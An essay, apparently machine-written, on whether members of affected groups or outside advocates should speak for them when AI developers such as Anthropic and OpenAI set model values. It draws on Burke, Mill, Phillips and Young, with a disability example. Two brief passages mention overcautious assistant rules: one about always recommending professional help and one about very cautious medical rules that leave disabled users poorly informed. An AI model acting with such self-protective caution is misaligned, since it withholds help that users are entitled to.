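# Descriptive and virtual representation of affected groups in setting the values of AI systems

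## Who speaks for a group when an AI system's values are set

Descriptive and virtual representation are two ways of putting a group's interests before people making a decision that affects it. In descriptive representation, the people who speak for the group share its characteristics or, more importantly, its experiences. In virtual representation, the speaker argues for the group's interests without belonging to it or holding a mandate from it. Political theorists developed both ideas to think about parliaments and the people excluded from them.

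The same ideas now apply to artificial intelligence, because a few companies decide how systems with very large numbers of users should behave. Some of their rules affect the lives of certain people in a distinctive way. These people are an affected group, whatever their share of the population. For example, a rule about religious advice affects the followers of a small faith, and a rule about disability affects disabled people. The company can ask members of the group what the rule should be, ask somebody who knows about them, or rely on its own staff.

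### How an AI system comes to have values

A language model first learns to predict text that contains a wide range of opinions and styles. Its developer then trains it further to favor some behaviors over others. The system's "values" are the fairly stable pattern of behavior that results, including what it refuses, whether it puts honesty or kindness first when they conflict, and what tone it takes with someone in distress. Developers shape that pattern through human ratings, written documents and public input, usually in combination.

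In training on human ratings, people compare several answers to the same prompt. The developer trains a second model to predict which answer the raters would prefer, then adjusts the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. The values come from the raters' many small judgments, the instructions they received and the developer's choice of raters, and nobody has to write them down as principles.

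Writing down the principles for an AI system makes it possible to see which ones were chosen and who chose them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explained in 2023 that it drew its first published "constitution" from the UN Declaration of Human Rights, industry practice on trust and safety, and principles proposed by other laboratories. In a later post, it acknowledged "the outsized role we as developers play in selecting these values".

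Anthropic's current document, *Claude's Constitution*, dates from January 2026. The company uses it in training and treats it as the final authority on how Claude should behave. Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, wrote most of it, and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections. Several Claude models commented on drafts and often supplied first-draft text. Anthropic also thanks 17 outside commenters by name, including the philosopher Will MacAskill, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain and two Catholic clergymen. It does not describe any of them as speaking for a group.

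Anthropic has since consulted more widely. Its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) reports dialogues with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. One participant, the rabbi and ethicist Mois Navon, said that Anthropic wanted feedback on the constitution from different wisdom traditions, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic is turning to religion to shape Claude’s values*. The same newspaper's *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* reports that many of these meetings were private and that many of the scholars signed nondisclosure agreements. There may be good reasons for confidentiality, since Anthropic was showing its guests unpublished research, but it makes it hard for ordinary members of a tradition to check what a scholar said on its behalf.

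OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. The version of 29 October 2026, which OpenAI introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* also reports.

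The Model Spec has no single main author. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes an internal process in which any employee may comment or propose a change. Dozens of people have contributed text, and staff from research, policy, legal, communications and other departments give input before a broad group of them approves the result. Members of the public can comment through feedback forms, published criticism and organised exercises. OpenAI does not leave these choices to an ever more capable model because, it argues, intelligence does not settle which trade-offs to make where people disagree about ethics. If that is right, the choices depend on someone's judgment, and it matters whose judgment that is.

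In public input exercises, AI companies consult people outside the company. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to difficult prompts, and OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some of the changes, deferred some and set others aside.

At both Anthropic and OpenAI, employees write drafts, outsiders comment on them and the company decides. Neither Anthropic's acknowledgements nor OpenAI's account of its process mentions a reserved place for members of an affected group.

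### What it means to represent a group

The standard vocabulary comes from the political theorist Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), which distinguishes several ideas that people often confuse. Formal representation concerns authorization, the right to speak for others because they gave it, and accountability, the duty to answer to them afterwards. Descriptive representation is "standing for" people by being like them. Substantive representation is "acting for" a group by promoting its interests, whoever does so.

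A group can have descriptive representation without much substantive representation, and the reverse. A company might invite a blind person to a meeting about image descriptions and then talk only about fonts, which gives blind people descriptive representation but very little substantive representation. A sighted engineer might fight for months to get the descriptions right, which gives them substantive representation without descriptive representation. Pitkin doubted that we can predict much about what a representative will do from their resemblance to the people they represent. Her distinctions leave open whether having members of a group present helps promote the group's interests, which is an empirical question.

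Virtual representation is a claim to act in a group's interests without resembling its members or being authorized by them. Its best-known defender is Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century British politician. Opponents often argue for what the political theorist Anne Phillips calls presence, meaning participation by members of the group themselves. Much of their case rests on lived experience, the knowledge a person gains by being in a situation rather than by being told about it. People who share a visible characteristic can differ in this experience. For example, someone who has used a wheelchair since early childhood may know quite different things from someone who started using one last month.

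In 1999 the political scientist Jane Mansbridge distinguished two forms of descriptive representation. In the microcosmic form, the whole body is a miniature of the population. A mini-public, a small panel usually chosen by lot to deliberate on a question, aims at something like this. The selective form adds members of particular groups that would otherwise have too few representatives or none.

The difference is large for small groups. Suppose that one in a thousand people has a certain severe disability. A random panel of 100 then has about a 90 per cent chance of including none of them, and even a random sample of 1,000 has about a 37 per cent chance (0.999^1,000). A panel of 100 that mirrors the population will therefore usually leave such a group out, and an organiser who wants its members present has to recruit them deliberately.

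How much their absence matters depends on what the body does with the views it hears. It may aggregate them by counting votes or preferences. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described an ideal of this kind in 2025, saying that ChatGPT should reflect "that weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view", as quoted in Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026). If everyone's view has equal weight, one person in a thousand can move the average by at most a thousandth of the scale. Averaging can also blur the views that go into it. Paolo Carozza, a member of Meta's independent Oversight Board, warned that combining religious traditions in an AI system could homogenize them, according to The Korea Times' *Tech companies turn to religion to make AI moral* (2026).

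Deliberation means weighing reasons together. A single participant can change the outcome by raising a point nobody else had thought of, so a group's share of the seats matters less than whether its reasons come up at all. OpenAI's ranking exercise was mainly aggregative, since participants ranked the answers by their own preferences, and OpenAI listed more time for deliberation as something later work would need. Anthropic's religious dialogues look more like deliberation, though the company picked the guests.

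### A rule for talking about disability

Suppose a thirty-year-old woman injures her spinal cord in a road accident. She cannot move her legs and has little use of her hands. Three weeks later, awake at night in a rehabilitation ward, she asks the AI assistant on her phone what her life will be like.

The developer has to decide, by a rule or some other means, how the assistant should answer. It could begin with condolences and an honest list of what she has lost. It could begin with the lives that people with similar injuries lead, including those who describe their lives as good. Or it could keep to the medical facts and let her ask for more. Each answer conveys a picture of life with a severe disability, and she may have that picture in mind when she decides about treatment, work or where to live. The same answers will also reach relatives, employers and strangers, who will then treat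 disabled people accordingly.

Existing guidance helps only partly. In OpenAI's scheme, a default is the assistant's best guess at good behaviour when the user has not stated a preference, and the user can steer away from it. The woman on the ward would struggle to do so because she does not yet know the life she is asking about. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the October Spec's warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should instead raise overlooked considerations and help the user reflect. That seems right, but someone has to know which considerations a newly disabled person tends to overlook.

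Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, and one of its examples is close to this case. It fears that if it taught Claude always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, Claude might learn to care more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. But without such a rule, the model's judgment about disabled life would still depend on its training text, and much of the text on that subject was presumably written by people who have never been disabled.

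One of several people who could advise the developer is a panel member who has lived with a similar injury for fifteen years. She offers descriptive representation. She remembers the first months and knows what came after them, which the woman on the ward cannot yet know. But she may not know what the same injury means for someone poorer, older or more alone than she is, and disabled people did not elect her.

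A rehabilitation doctor would be a virtual representative. He has seen hundreds of patients through their first year, far more cases than any one patient knows, but he meets most of them in hospital, at a bad time, and sees little of how they live ten years later. A philosopher who works on well-being would also be a virtual representative. She may have no experience with disability, but she can separate questions that others confuse, such as whether an impairment itself makes a life worse and whether the harm comes from how other people respond to it.

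A disability charity is harder to classify. If disabled members elect its board, they authorize it to speak for them and it answers to them, though perhaps not to the many disabled people who never joined. If donors and non-disabled trustees run it, its claim to speak is closer to the doctor's.

Lastly, the developer could prompt a language model to answer as a person with a spinal injury. The model would then be an AI stand-in, which is an AI agent or prompted model that speaks for an absent person, group or viewpoint. It costs little, is always available, and can draw on more first-person accounts than any doctor will read. But it has never been injured, and disabled people cannot remove it from the role if it gets things wrong. Anthropic already accepts draft text from Claude models, although it does not present the models as the voice of any human group.

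### Three questions, four positions

Arguments about these advisers tend to mix three questions.

The first question is who knows what the affected people's interests are. The doctor and the panel member may disagree about what the woman on the ward most needs to hear, and at least one may be mistaken. Evidence can help, such as comparisons of what outsiders predict about disabled people's lives with what disabled people report.

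Another question is who can make others take the interest seriously. Suppose the doctor and the panel member give the developer the same advice for the same reasons. The two versions then have equal justificatory force (how well the reasons support the conclusion), but they may differ in rhetorical force (how far they move their hearers). Staff might nod at the doctor's version and forget it, then rewrite the rule after hearing the panel member's. Or they might act only on the doctor's, because they trust a professional over someone with a stake in the matter.

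Knowing a group's views and expressing them well is not enough to give someone the right to speak for it. A neighbour who knows exactly how you would vote still has no right to cast your ballot. Studies can establish whether a group chose a speaker or trusts her, but whether she must be chosen or trusted to speak for the group is a moral and political question.

A person can give different answers to the three questions. For instance, they might hold that doctors know enough to write a good rule but have no right to settle it without involving disabled people. The four main positions differ largely in which question they put first.

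Defenders of virtual representation hold that anyone with enough knowledge, skill and goodwill can argue for a group's interests, so its members need not take part. Their most direct opponents hold that members must speak for themselves, because outsiders cannot fully match the knowledge and standing that come from experience. A third, conditional view is that shared experience matters a great deal in some circumstances, such as when the group distrusts those in charge or its interests are still uncrystallized (not yet worked out as positions, because the issue is new), but that its drawbacks may outweigh its benefits in others. A fourth position holds that the right to speak for a group depends on authorization and accountability, not on resemblance to its members.

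For the disability rule, these views differ on whom the developer should invite. A developer who accepts the virtual view could begin with the doctor and the philosopher, while one who thinks that members must speak would wait until disabled people had joined. On the conditional view, the developer would first ask how far disabled people trust the company and whether they have had time to form an opinion on what assistants should tell newly injured people. On the fourth view, the charity with an elected board would have a better claim to speak for disabled people than the panel member, however much she knows.

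## The case for virtual representation

Suppose the developer in the disability example asks only the rehabilitation doctor and the philosopher. A defender of virtual representation would say that this can be enough, because people deliberate about a rule to find the reasons for and against it, and a reason counts equally whoever gives it. For example, many newly injured people might expect the rest of their lives to feel like the first month, and an assistant that opens with a list of losses might strengthen that expectation. If so, that is a reason to write the rule differently, whether it comes from a patient, a doctor or a philosopher who found it in a book.

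On this view, deliberation fails a group only when nobody gives its reasons or when the listeners weigh them badly. Members of the group may bring reasons that nobody else had thought of, but so may an outsider who has studied the group's situation. Virtual representation is also practical, because a developer with users in most countries cannot seat a member of every affected group, but one well-prepared advocate can present the reasons of several. People who are ill or exhausted do not have to describe their bodies to strangers, and a single member does not have to stand in for a group whose members disagree.

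### Burke and the Irish Catholics

In eighteenth-century Britain, defenders of the existing Parliament commonly used the phrase "virtual representation" to argue that large towns that elected no member had no real grievance. Burke used it for a different purpose in *A Letter to Sir Hercules Langrishe on the Catholics of Ireland* (1792). Langrishe sat in the Irish House of Commons and had written to Burke about Catholic hopes for relief from the laws against them. Catholics made up two thirds of the Irish population by Burke's estimate, but they could neither vote nor sit in Parliament.

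In the letter excerpted in his *Miscellaneous Writings*, Burke sets two conditions for virtual representation. Representatives and the people in whose name they act must have a "communion of interests" and a sympathy in feelings and desires. The represented need not have chosen their representatives. Burke thought this arrangement was in many cases "even better than the actual", because voters may choose badly, whereas "common interest and common sentiment are rarely mistaken".

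Burke then warned that virtual representation cannot last long without "a substratum in the actual", by which he meant some working relation between the member and the people concerned. People who must keep asking each other for favours pay each other some attention and in time become acquainted. In Ireland this tie was missing. Burke was sure that thousands of people there had never talked to a Catholic except when speaking to servants or a gardener's workmen, or asking the way. He remembered a man, good in many respects, who advertised for a blacksmith and added that he must be a Protestant.

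Burke wrote that candidates for Parliament "neither loved, nor respected, nor feared" Irish Catholics, who could not vote. He had reason to believe that some landlords refused to let land to them because tenants without votes were no use at elections. He concluded that Irish Catholics had no actual representation and, if possible, even less virtual representation, because the people who held power over them were hostile to them as a class.

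Burke therefore used virtual representation to argue against excluding Catholics from elections. VoegelinView's *The True Sense of the People* suggests that scholars of racial and ethnic politics might find him a surprising ally. But he favoured giving Catholics only some share in elections, under qualifications, and disliked proposals for anything close to universal voting. By his test, the rehabilitation doctor could speak for disabled people if he kept dealing with them and had some reason to care what they thought of him, but an engineer who had only read about them could not.

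### Interests that other people can find out

Burke's confidence in common interest makes sense given how he understood interests. Pitkin, in her study of representation, reads him as thinking of a few broad and stable interests, such as farming or trade, that exist apart from anyone's opinion of them. A port needs a deep harbour whether or not its dockers can explain why, and the member for another port will understand the need and have his own reasons to argue for it. A careful outsider can therefore identify such interests without being told about them.

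But if people partly work out what they want by talking to each other, there may be nothing complete for the outsider to find. In *A "Politics of Ideas" and Women's Citizenship*, the sociologist Kate Nash (1997) reports Phillips's observation that people have tended to see class interests as objective, which made it seem natural for advocates from outside a class to represent them. Women's interests have not looked so clear-cut. How plausible virtual representation seems therefore depends a good deal on whether people see the interest as already settled.

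The American colonists had rejected the doctrine a generation before Burke's letter. Defenders of Parliament's taxes on the colonies in the 1760s argued that Parliament represented the colonists virtually, as it did the many people in Britain who had no vote. *The Founders' Legal Case* recounts the colonists' reply that British subjects owed no taxes except by their consent "in person, or by deputation". Even if Parliament had understood their interests well, it would not have had their consent.

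Colonial writers also argued that members of Parliament did not share the colonists' interests. A member who taxed voteless people in Leeds would usually tax himself and his own voters too, but taxing Boston reduced the tax burden at home. This argument is consistent with Burke's test but implies that Parliament failed it. An AI developer can fail it in the same way. For example, a very cautious rule about medical topics might protect the company from complaints while leaving disabled users badly informed.

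### Representing discourses instead of people

In *Discursive Representation*, the political theorists Dryzek and Niemeyer (2008) go further than Burke in separating the speaker from the group. They propose an assembly that represents discourses rather than people. They use "discourse" to mean a shared way of making sense of an issue, including typical metaphors and assumptions about what exists, who can act, what motives people have and which relationships are natural.

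Dryzek and Niemeyer open with the example of the singer Bono, who has said that he represents many people in Africa who never asked him to. They think he is best understood as claiming to represent a discourse about Africa, one that treats Africans as victims of injustice who have a moral claim on the wealthy. They concede that this discourse may be only weakly present in Africa itself.

Proponents argue first that virtual representation improves decisions. A proposal improves when critics can challenge it from every relevant perspective, so each perspective needs to be represented, however few people hold it. Even a view that nobody holds may help, which is presumably why the Catholic Church used to appoint a Devil's Advocate when it considered someone for sainthood. Allocating seats in proportion to numbers can do harm, because a group that leans one way at the start tends to move further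 in that direction as it deliberates. Virtual representation is attractive for a minority of one in a thousand, since its views could have as many seats as the majority's.

Dryzek and Niemeyer also cite an experiment by Weaver and colleagues (2007), in which the weight of a message depended more on how often someone repeated it than on how many people presented it. This result counts against allocating seats in proportion to group size. But it is also a problem for the wider case for virtual representation, because the listeners apparently responded to repetition, which does not make a reason any better.

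Filling such a chamber is largely a matter of social science. The method they describe in most detail is Q methodology, in which people rank statements about an issue:

1. Researchers collect several hundred statements from sources such as discussion groups, newspaper letters, talk radio and political speeches.
2. They select 35 to 60 statements that cover the different elements of a discourse. For the disability rule, these might include "A spinal injury is above all a medical problem" and "Most of the difficulty comes from stairs, employers and other people's attitudes".
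3. A random sample of perhaps several hundred people sorts the statements into categories from "most agree" to "most disagree".
4. The researchers run a factor analysis, a statistical procedure that looks for rankings with a similar pattern and reduces them to a small number of typical ones. They interpret each typical ranking as a discourse.
5. They calculate each person's loading, which is the correlation between that person's ranking and each typical one. The people with the highest loadings become candidates to represent the discourse.

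Each discourse should have several representatives, so that its influence does not depend on how well one person speaks. The whole forum could be as small as 15 to 20 people. Random selection would need a much larger body to be reasonably sure of including every discourse, and quotas for age, income or ethnicity do not guarantee that the people chosen think differently.

In a study of Russia in the late 1990s, the method identified three discourses. One combined disapproval of both the Soviet past and the post-communist present with hope for economic development under a disciplined autocracy. The two people who tied for the highest loading on it, at 60 where 100 would be perfect agreement, were a student who described herself as a nonpartisan atheist and a construction worker who claimed not to care about politics. An organiser who chose people by occupation would have had no reason to think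 either could speak for the other.

Choosing the people with the highest loadings on each discourse may amount to choosing extremists, since most people draw on several discourses. Dryzek and Niemeyer suggest that such extremists may be good at generating ideas, while people who share in several discourses may be better at reaching a verdict, though they admit that this is speculative. Researchers can also identify discourses from historical studies when the discourses are well known, or through long interviews when a discourse has yet to take shape in anyone's mind.

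A representative is not elected, so she cannot be voted out for speaking badly. She must instead keep speaking in terms that make sense within her discourse, and justify any change of mind in those terms. An environmentalist who stops speaking of nature's intrinsic value and talks only about its economic benefits may fail this test. The organisers could give representatives some authorization by asking the people who load highly on a discourse to choose a representative from among themselves, and by inviting public comment on the forum's make-up.

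People chosen in this way believe what they say, but they need not belong to the group they talk about. An able-bodied architect might have the highest loading on the view that barriers cause most of the difficulty in disabled people's lives. Dryzek and Niemeyer do not insist that the representatives be particular persons, so a language model could in principle represent a discourse.

The scheme's main weakness here is that it represents discourses, which Dryzek and Niemeyer themselves distinguish from interests. Interests can exist without any discourse, so a chamber could include every existing discourse about spinal injury and still miss something important that nobody has yet put into words. The sampling makes this more likely for small groups, since a random sample of a few hundred people, like a random panel, will usually include nobody with a rare disability. Long interviews with disabled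 people would help, but they would bring members of the group back into the process, at least as informants.

### Imagining people who are absent

Millions of people cannot hold a face-to-face discussion, so in *Democratic Deliberation Within* the political theorist Robert Goodin shifts much of deliberation into individual reflection. He argues that other people need not be "conversationally present" if they are "imaginatively present" to those who decide. In his later book, Goodin (2003) suggests that we put ourselves in other people's positions and ask what they would say about a proposal.

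Ralston's *Dewey and Goodin on the Value of Monological Deliberation* (2010) compares this with the American philosopher John Dewey's account of moral deliberation, in which a person holds off acting, mentally rehearses the possible actions and their consequences, and then decides. An engineer could deliberate this way about the disability rule by stopping at each draft answer and asking how it would sound to the woman on the ward, to her mother, and to somebody who has used a wheelchair for fifteen years.

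Goodin does not want to abolish discussion, and Ralston stresses that both Goodin and Dewey leave a place for it. There is some evidence that the usual emphasis on talk understates the importance of private reflection. Goodin and Niemeyer studied a citizens' jury on an environmental issue in Australia in *When Does Deliberation Begin* (2003). The jurors' attitudes changed more during the information phase, which involved a lot of internal reflection, than during the formal discussion.

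That was one jury on one issue. The organisers also gave it information, so the result does not show how well people imagine others when they have only their own assumptions. The engineer's imagined wheelchair user will know only what the engineer knows. If the engineer believes that life with a spinal injury is mostly misery, the imagined person will probably agree with her, and she will not be able to discover her mistake through imagination alone.

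### Nash's politics of ideas

In *The Politics of Presence* (1995), Phillips contrasts the politics of presence with a conventional "politics of ideas", in which representatives stand for party policies and voters' beliefs. She argues that concerns women have not yet formulated can reach the agenda only if women are present. Nash finds this convincing as a criticism of ordinary party politics, but doubts that presence itself brings these concerns onto the agenda.

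Nash argues that a woman may bring vague or half-formed experiences to a policy meeting, but these have no effect until somebody puts them into words as "a woman's perspective", and there are always several ways to do that. In an example she takes from Phillips, Norwegian women members of parliament divided by party over which child care policy was in women's interests. Those on the right wanted to raise the value of the work women do at home, while those on the left wanted more public child care so that more women could take jobs.

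Nash prefers Ernesto Laclau and Chantal Mouffe's theory of hegemony, which holds that political change comes from linking existing ideas in new ways that win over previously hostile people, and then building the result into institutions. One of her examples is Eleanor Rathbone, a British feminist who persuaded William Beveridge, the architect of the post-war welfare state, to award family allowances to women. Rathbone and her allies used the language of liberal citizenship to argue that the state should recognise care in the home.

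It is unclear whether this example favours outsiders. Rathbone was a woman, so she belonged to the group as Nash describes it, but she was unmarried and childless, and the policy was mainly about mothers. Nash calls a politics of ideas "at least as important" as presence and treats the effect of having more women in politics as an empirical question, though she does not claim that outsiders suffice. Her argument weakens the assumption that a member of the group will turn her experience into a political reason once she has a seat, but it does not show that people without the experience would have found that reason.

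### Groups that cannot speak

Virtual representation is the only kind available to some groups. A newborn baby cannot comment on a rule, and people who will be born in 2150 cannot attend a meeting this year, so someone else has to argue for them. *Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning* (2022) lists some possible arrangements, including an ombudsman, reserved seats in elected assemblies and a randomly selected second chamber. In each case, living people have to interpret the interests of people who cannot correct them. Dryzek and Tanasoca (2021), in *Democratizing Intergenerational, Interspecies, and Ecological Justice*, look to moral imagination because neither future people nor non-humans can help work out what justice means.

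Goodin (1996), in *Enfranchising the Earth, and its Alternatives*, makes a similar case for nature. He revives the notion of "encapsulated" interests, meaning interests that other people have made part of their own. He admits that the notion is discredited in other contexts. People once argued, for instance, that wives needed no vote because their husbands' interests included theirs. Unlike a river, wives could say that this was false, and many did.

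Because of this difference, the argument from necessity does not extend to people who can speak. A baby cannot say what it needs, so an adult's informed guess is plainly better than nothing. But a doctor can ask disabled adults what they need. Even if his guess is much better than nothing, it could still be worse than their answer.

Future people also cannot object when they are misrepresented or neglected, as living people who are able to speak can. *The Politics of Non‐Existence* distinguishes these two failures. Misrepresentation means getting future people's interests wrong, through ignorance, bias or design. Negligence means not giving those interests proper consideration, which is a problem of motivation. According to the article, inclusive deliberation would probably remedy misrepresentation but do less about negligence.

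It is also easy to count too many people as unable to speak. Some adults who do not talk can communicate well with a device or gestures, and a group that is expensive to reach can still speak for itself. The Irish Catholics spoke for themselves through a committee and a petition. The woman on the ward cannot yet speak for her later self, but people who have lived with a similar injury for years can describe that life to a developer.

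### What the case depends on

For groups that can speak, the claim that outsiders are enough needs three premises:

- Someone can state the group's interest in full, leaving out nothing that matters to the decision.
- People outside the group can do this, using what they have read, heard or imagined.
- Hearers give the argument the same weight whoever makes it.

Any of these premises can fail while the others hold. For example, disabled people might be able to explain exactly what they want from an AI assistant, while the doctor who speaks for them gets it wrong. If all three held, the group's reasons would get a full and fair hearing, but the American colonists' question of who had consented would remain.

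## The case that members of the group must speak

Burke thought virtual representation had failed Irish Catholics because the people with power over them were hostile. The philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that it can fail even when the powerful mean well. This possibility is more worrying for an AI developer, whose staff may have good intentions toward disabled people and still write a bad rule for them.

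### Overlooked by people who mean well

Mill held that people's rights and interests are secure only when they can and habitually do stand up for them. He wrote that "in the absence of its natural defenders" an excluded group's interest is always in danger of being overlooked, and that when the powerful do look at it, they see it very differently from the people it concerns. His argument does not require that everyone be selfish, or that a class holding power alone knowingly sacrifice anybody.

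Mill's example was the British working class, which had no direct part in government. He believed that the classes in power wanted to help working people and, if anything, were too generous. But he thought that hardly any member of Parliament ever looked at a question "with the eyes of a working man". On strikes, he doubted that even one leading member of either House saw any reason on the workers' side. He argued that people who had studied the subject knew otherwise, and that Parliament would have had to debate it much less superficially if strikers could have made themselves heard there.

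Mill wrote that the workers' view was sometimes quite as near the truth as the employers', though he did not claim it was generally nearer. So a group's absence can do damage even if the group is not right most of the time.

A developer's staff could make the same kind of mistake. They might spend weeks deciding how gently an assistant should break the bad news about a spinal injury, and never ask whether the assistant should assume that the user's life will now be bad.

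The strike example does not show that outsiders are unable to understand a group. Mill was no labourer, and he evidently understood the strikers' case. He complained that the people in Parliament had not taken the trouble to understand it. He also did not ask for working-class members in proportion to their numbers. Phillips (2000), in *Democracy and the Representation of Difference and The Politics of Presence*, points out that Mill wanted minority opinions to have their share of seats but had no interest in drawing representatives from different occupations or social strata.

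Mill also cared about how participation affects the participants. He thought that having to "plead from outside the door" to those who decide their fate discourages a person, and a whole class even more. He also thought that carrying out a public function educates people whose daily work gives them little reason to think beyond themselves. Even a good advocate cannot provide this benefit. A disabled person who helps write one rule for an AI system learns how such rules are made, and will probably find it easier to challenge the next one.

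### Why it matters who has the ideas

In *The Politics of Presence*, Phillips describes conventional party politics as treating who expresses a belief as relatively unimportant. That is reasonable if the ideas on offer already cover what people care about. But if women had no part in drawing up the options, a woman may find that even the best one omits her main concern, and a man who argues faithfully for her choice will then omit it too. Similarly, a developer could ask disabled people to rank four draft answers for the woman on the ward. If all four answered the wrong question, the developer would not learn that from the ranking.

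Another of Phillips's arguments concerns representatives' discretion. If representatives only carried out a fixed programme, it would hardly matter who they were. But most people want them to use their own judgment and to think again after hearing from others. Judgment depends on knowledge, which depends partly on people's experience. Phillips concludes that the more a body deliberates, the more its social make-up matters.

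The virtual view holds almost the reverse, that who speaks matters less when there is deliberation. The disagreement is partly about what happens in a meeting. Suppose disabled people brief the rehabilitation doctor thoroughly before he meets the developer. He can pass on everything they told him, but if a company lawyer proposes new wording in the last half hour, the doctor has to guess what disabled people would think of it.

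Phillips thinks direct involvement matters more for some groups than for others. She finds it plausible that an agricultural expert could represent farmers' interests, but much less plausible that a male expert on gender could represent women's perspectives. She argues that if a group has long been subordinated or excluded, making policy without its direct involvement will be paternalistic and will almost certainly skew the results, even if the outsiders who speak for it are knowledgeable and trustworthy.

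Including members of the group may not be enough to change the results. In the 1997 British general election, the proportion of women in the House of Commons rose from just over 9 per cent to just over 18 per cent, mostly because of affirmative action by the Labour Party. The new Labour government then decided to end special benefits for single parents. Phillips asks what right the new women members would have had to oppose their party, since they had all stood as Labour candidates. A disabled employee of an AI company may be in a similar position, because she knows things her colleagues do not but also works for the company.

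Phillips therefore distinguishes between representing a group and giving its members a fairer share of the seats. In New Zealand, Maori voters on a separate electoral roll choose their own members of parliament, who answer to them but may be confined to Maori affairs. A quota for women candidates creates no such tie, so the women who win seats can speak on any subject and are not obliged to speak for women. Phillips prefers the quota because it does not treat people as if their group defined them entirely.

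Drude Dahlerup, a Danish political scientist who replied to Phillips in the same publication, thinks this takes Phillips back to a simple claim of justice, that women are half the population and so should have an equal share of the seats whatever they do with them. Dahlerup sees an advantage in this claim because women who rely on it don't have to prove that they make a difference. But the claim is less helpful to a group that makes up one in a thousand people. Its fair share of a small panel is usually no seat, so it needs the argument that its members know something the others do not.

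### Anonymity and essentialism

*The politics of presence revisited* (Phillips and Asenbaum, 2023) discusses whether people who take part in politics must show who they are. Asenbaum is interested in anonymity because it lets people express sides of themselves that they usually keep back. Phillips had earlier criticised the idea behind auditions in which musicians play behind a curtain, arguing that women should not have to hide their bodies to claim equal status.

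In the interview, Phillips accepts that anonymity is sometimes useful. A secret ballot protects voters from bullying, and anonymous contact helps people organise under a repressive state. But online anonymity encourages personal abuse and frees people from the responsibility to give evidence for their claims. She thinks democracy needs people to act, so anonymity has to end at some point.

The same considerations apply to a panel that deliberates only in text. A disabled participant who types under a pseudonym can avoid pity, and nobody can talk over her. But the others may assume that no one on the panel is disabled, and if someone makes an ignorant remark, she has to either disclose her disability or let it pass. Participants could also claim experiences they have never had. An organiser could reduce this last problem by checking participants' backgrounds privately and letting them decide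 what to tell the others.

Another common objection to presence is that it is essentialist, meaning that it treats all women, or all disabled people, as alike in some deep way. Phillips agrees that there is a difficulty, because feminists want gender to matter less but have to organise as women to bring this about. But she thinks critics exaggerate the danger. Black Lives Matter, for example, objects that police and courts treat Black people differently, but does not claim that Black people are different by nature. She concedes that her early work assumed rather stable identities and paid too little attention to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups.

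### Shared perspectives and different opinions

If members of a group share a position in society and not an essence, we need to know what that position gives them in common. Iris Marion Young (2006), in *Representação política, identidade e minorias*, a translated chapter of her book *Inclusion and Democracy*, distinguishes three things that a representative might represent:

- Interests are what affects people's prospects in life, including the means they need to reach their goals.
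- Opinions are the principles, values and priorities behind people's judgments about what should happen.
- A social perspective is the set of experiences, questions and assumptions from which people in a similar position begin to reason.

People who share a perspective can reach opposite conclusions from it. Young's example is the *Pittsburgh Courier*, an African American weekly. Its opinion pages ranged from right-wing libertarianism to socialism, and the people in its stories often had conflicting interests. But most of its stories were mainly about African Americans, and it covered national news in terms of what it meant for them.

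Another of her examples comes from the United States Senate. In 1992 several women who had worked for Senator Robert Packwood accused him of sexual harassment, and many of his colleagues were reluctant to hold hearings. Women from both houses of Congress called a press conference to demand an investigation. The women disagreed about politics and about whether Packwood was guilty, but they agreed that the accusations were serious enough to investigate, which many of the men did not seem to understand at first.

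Young's distinction answers part of the charge of essentialism, since the women in Congress needed to agree only on what deserved attention. It also suggests that a disabled panel member could contribute to the rule by asking, for example, why the assistant mentions care homes before wheelchairs. Her question could change what the panel discusses for the rest of the meeting, even though disabled people hold different views and she cannot report a shared one.

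The political theorist Melissa Williams doubts that perspectives and interests can be separated so neatly. According to Young, Williams thinks a shared perspective helps set the limits within which members interpret their interests differently. Young accepts that a perspective helps people work out what is in their interest, but insists that people in similar positions often find that their interests differ.

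In *Voice, Trust, and Memory* (1998), Williams gives three arguments for choosing a marginalised group's representatives from among its members. The argument from voice, which is close to Young's, is that members have a distinct understanding of how policies affect them, and a deliberating body will probably lack it if they are absent. The argument from trust is that people who have good reason to feel betrayed by a more powerful group cannot be expected to trust that group with their interests. The argument from memory is that members share a history of discrimination, which affects how they understand their present situation and distinguishes their claim to representation from that of an ordinary interest group.

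The three grounds do not always apply together. Suppose the doctor wants the assistant to mention, neutrally, that some patients with severe injuries decide to stop treatment. A disabled person who remembers how often others have judged lives like hers not worth living may hear a suggestion in that sentence, and the doctor may miss it. In this case, her memory adds to what she can contribute. Trust is a separate ground, because disabled people might distrust the doctor even if his advice were perfect. But a disabled adviser whom the company picked may not earn much trust either.

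### What a social position lets people know

The main idea of standpoint theory, which feminist philosophers adapted from Marxism, is that people's social position affects what they can easily find out. People at the bottom of an unequal relationship may notice features of it that people at the top have little reason to see. For example, a wheelchair user has to know which entrances have steps, while a colleague who walks through the same entrances every day may not have noticed.

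Nancy Hartsock, who developed a feminist version of standpoint theory in the 1980s, held that people achieve a standpoint by analysing their situation and struggling together to change it. On her view, the knowledge does not come automatically with their position, so some members of a group may lack it. This fits Nash's point that half-formed experience has no effect until someone puts it into words.

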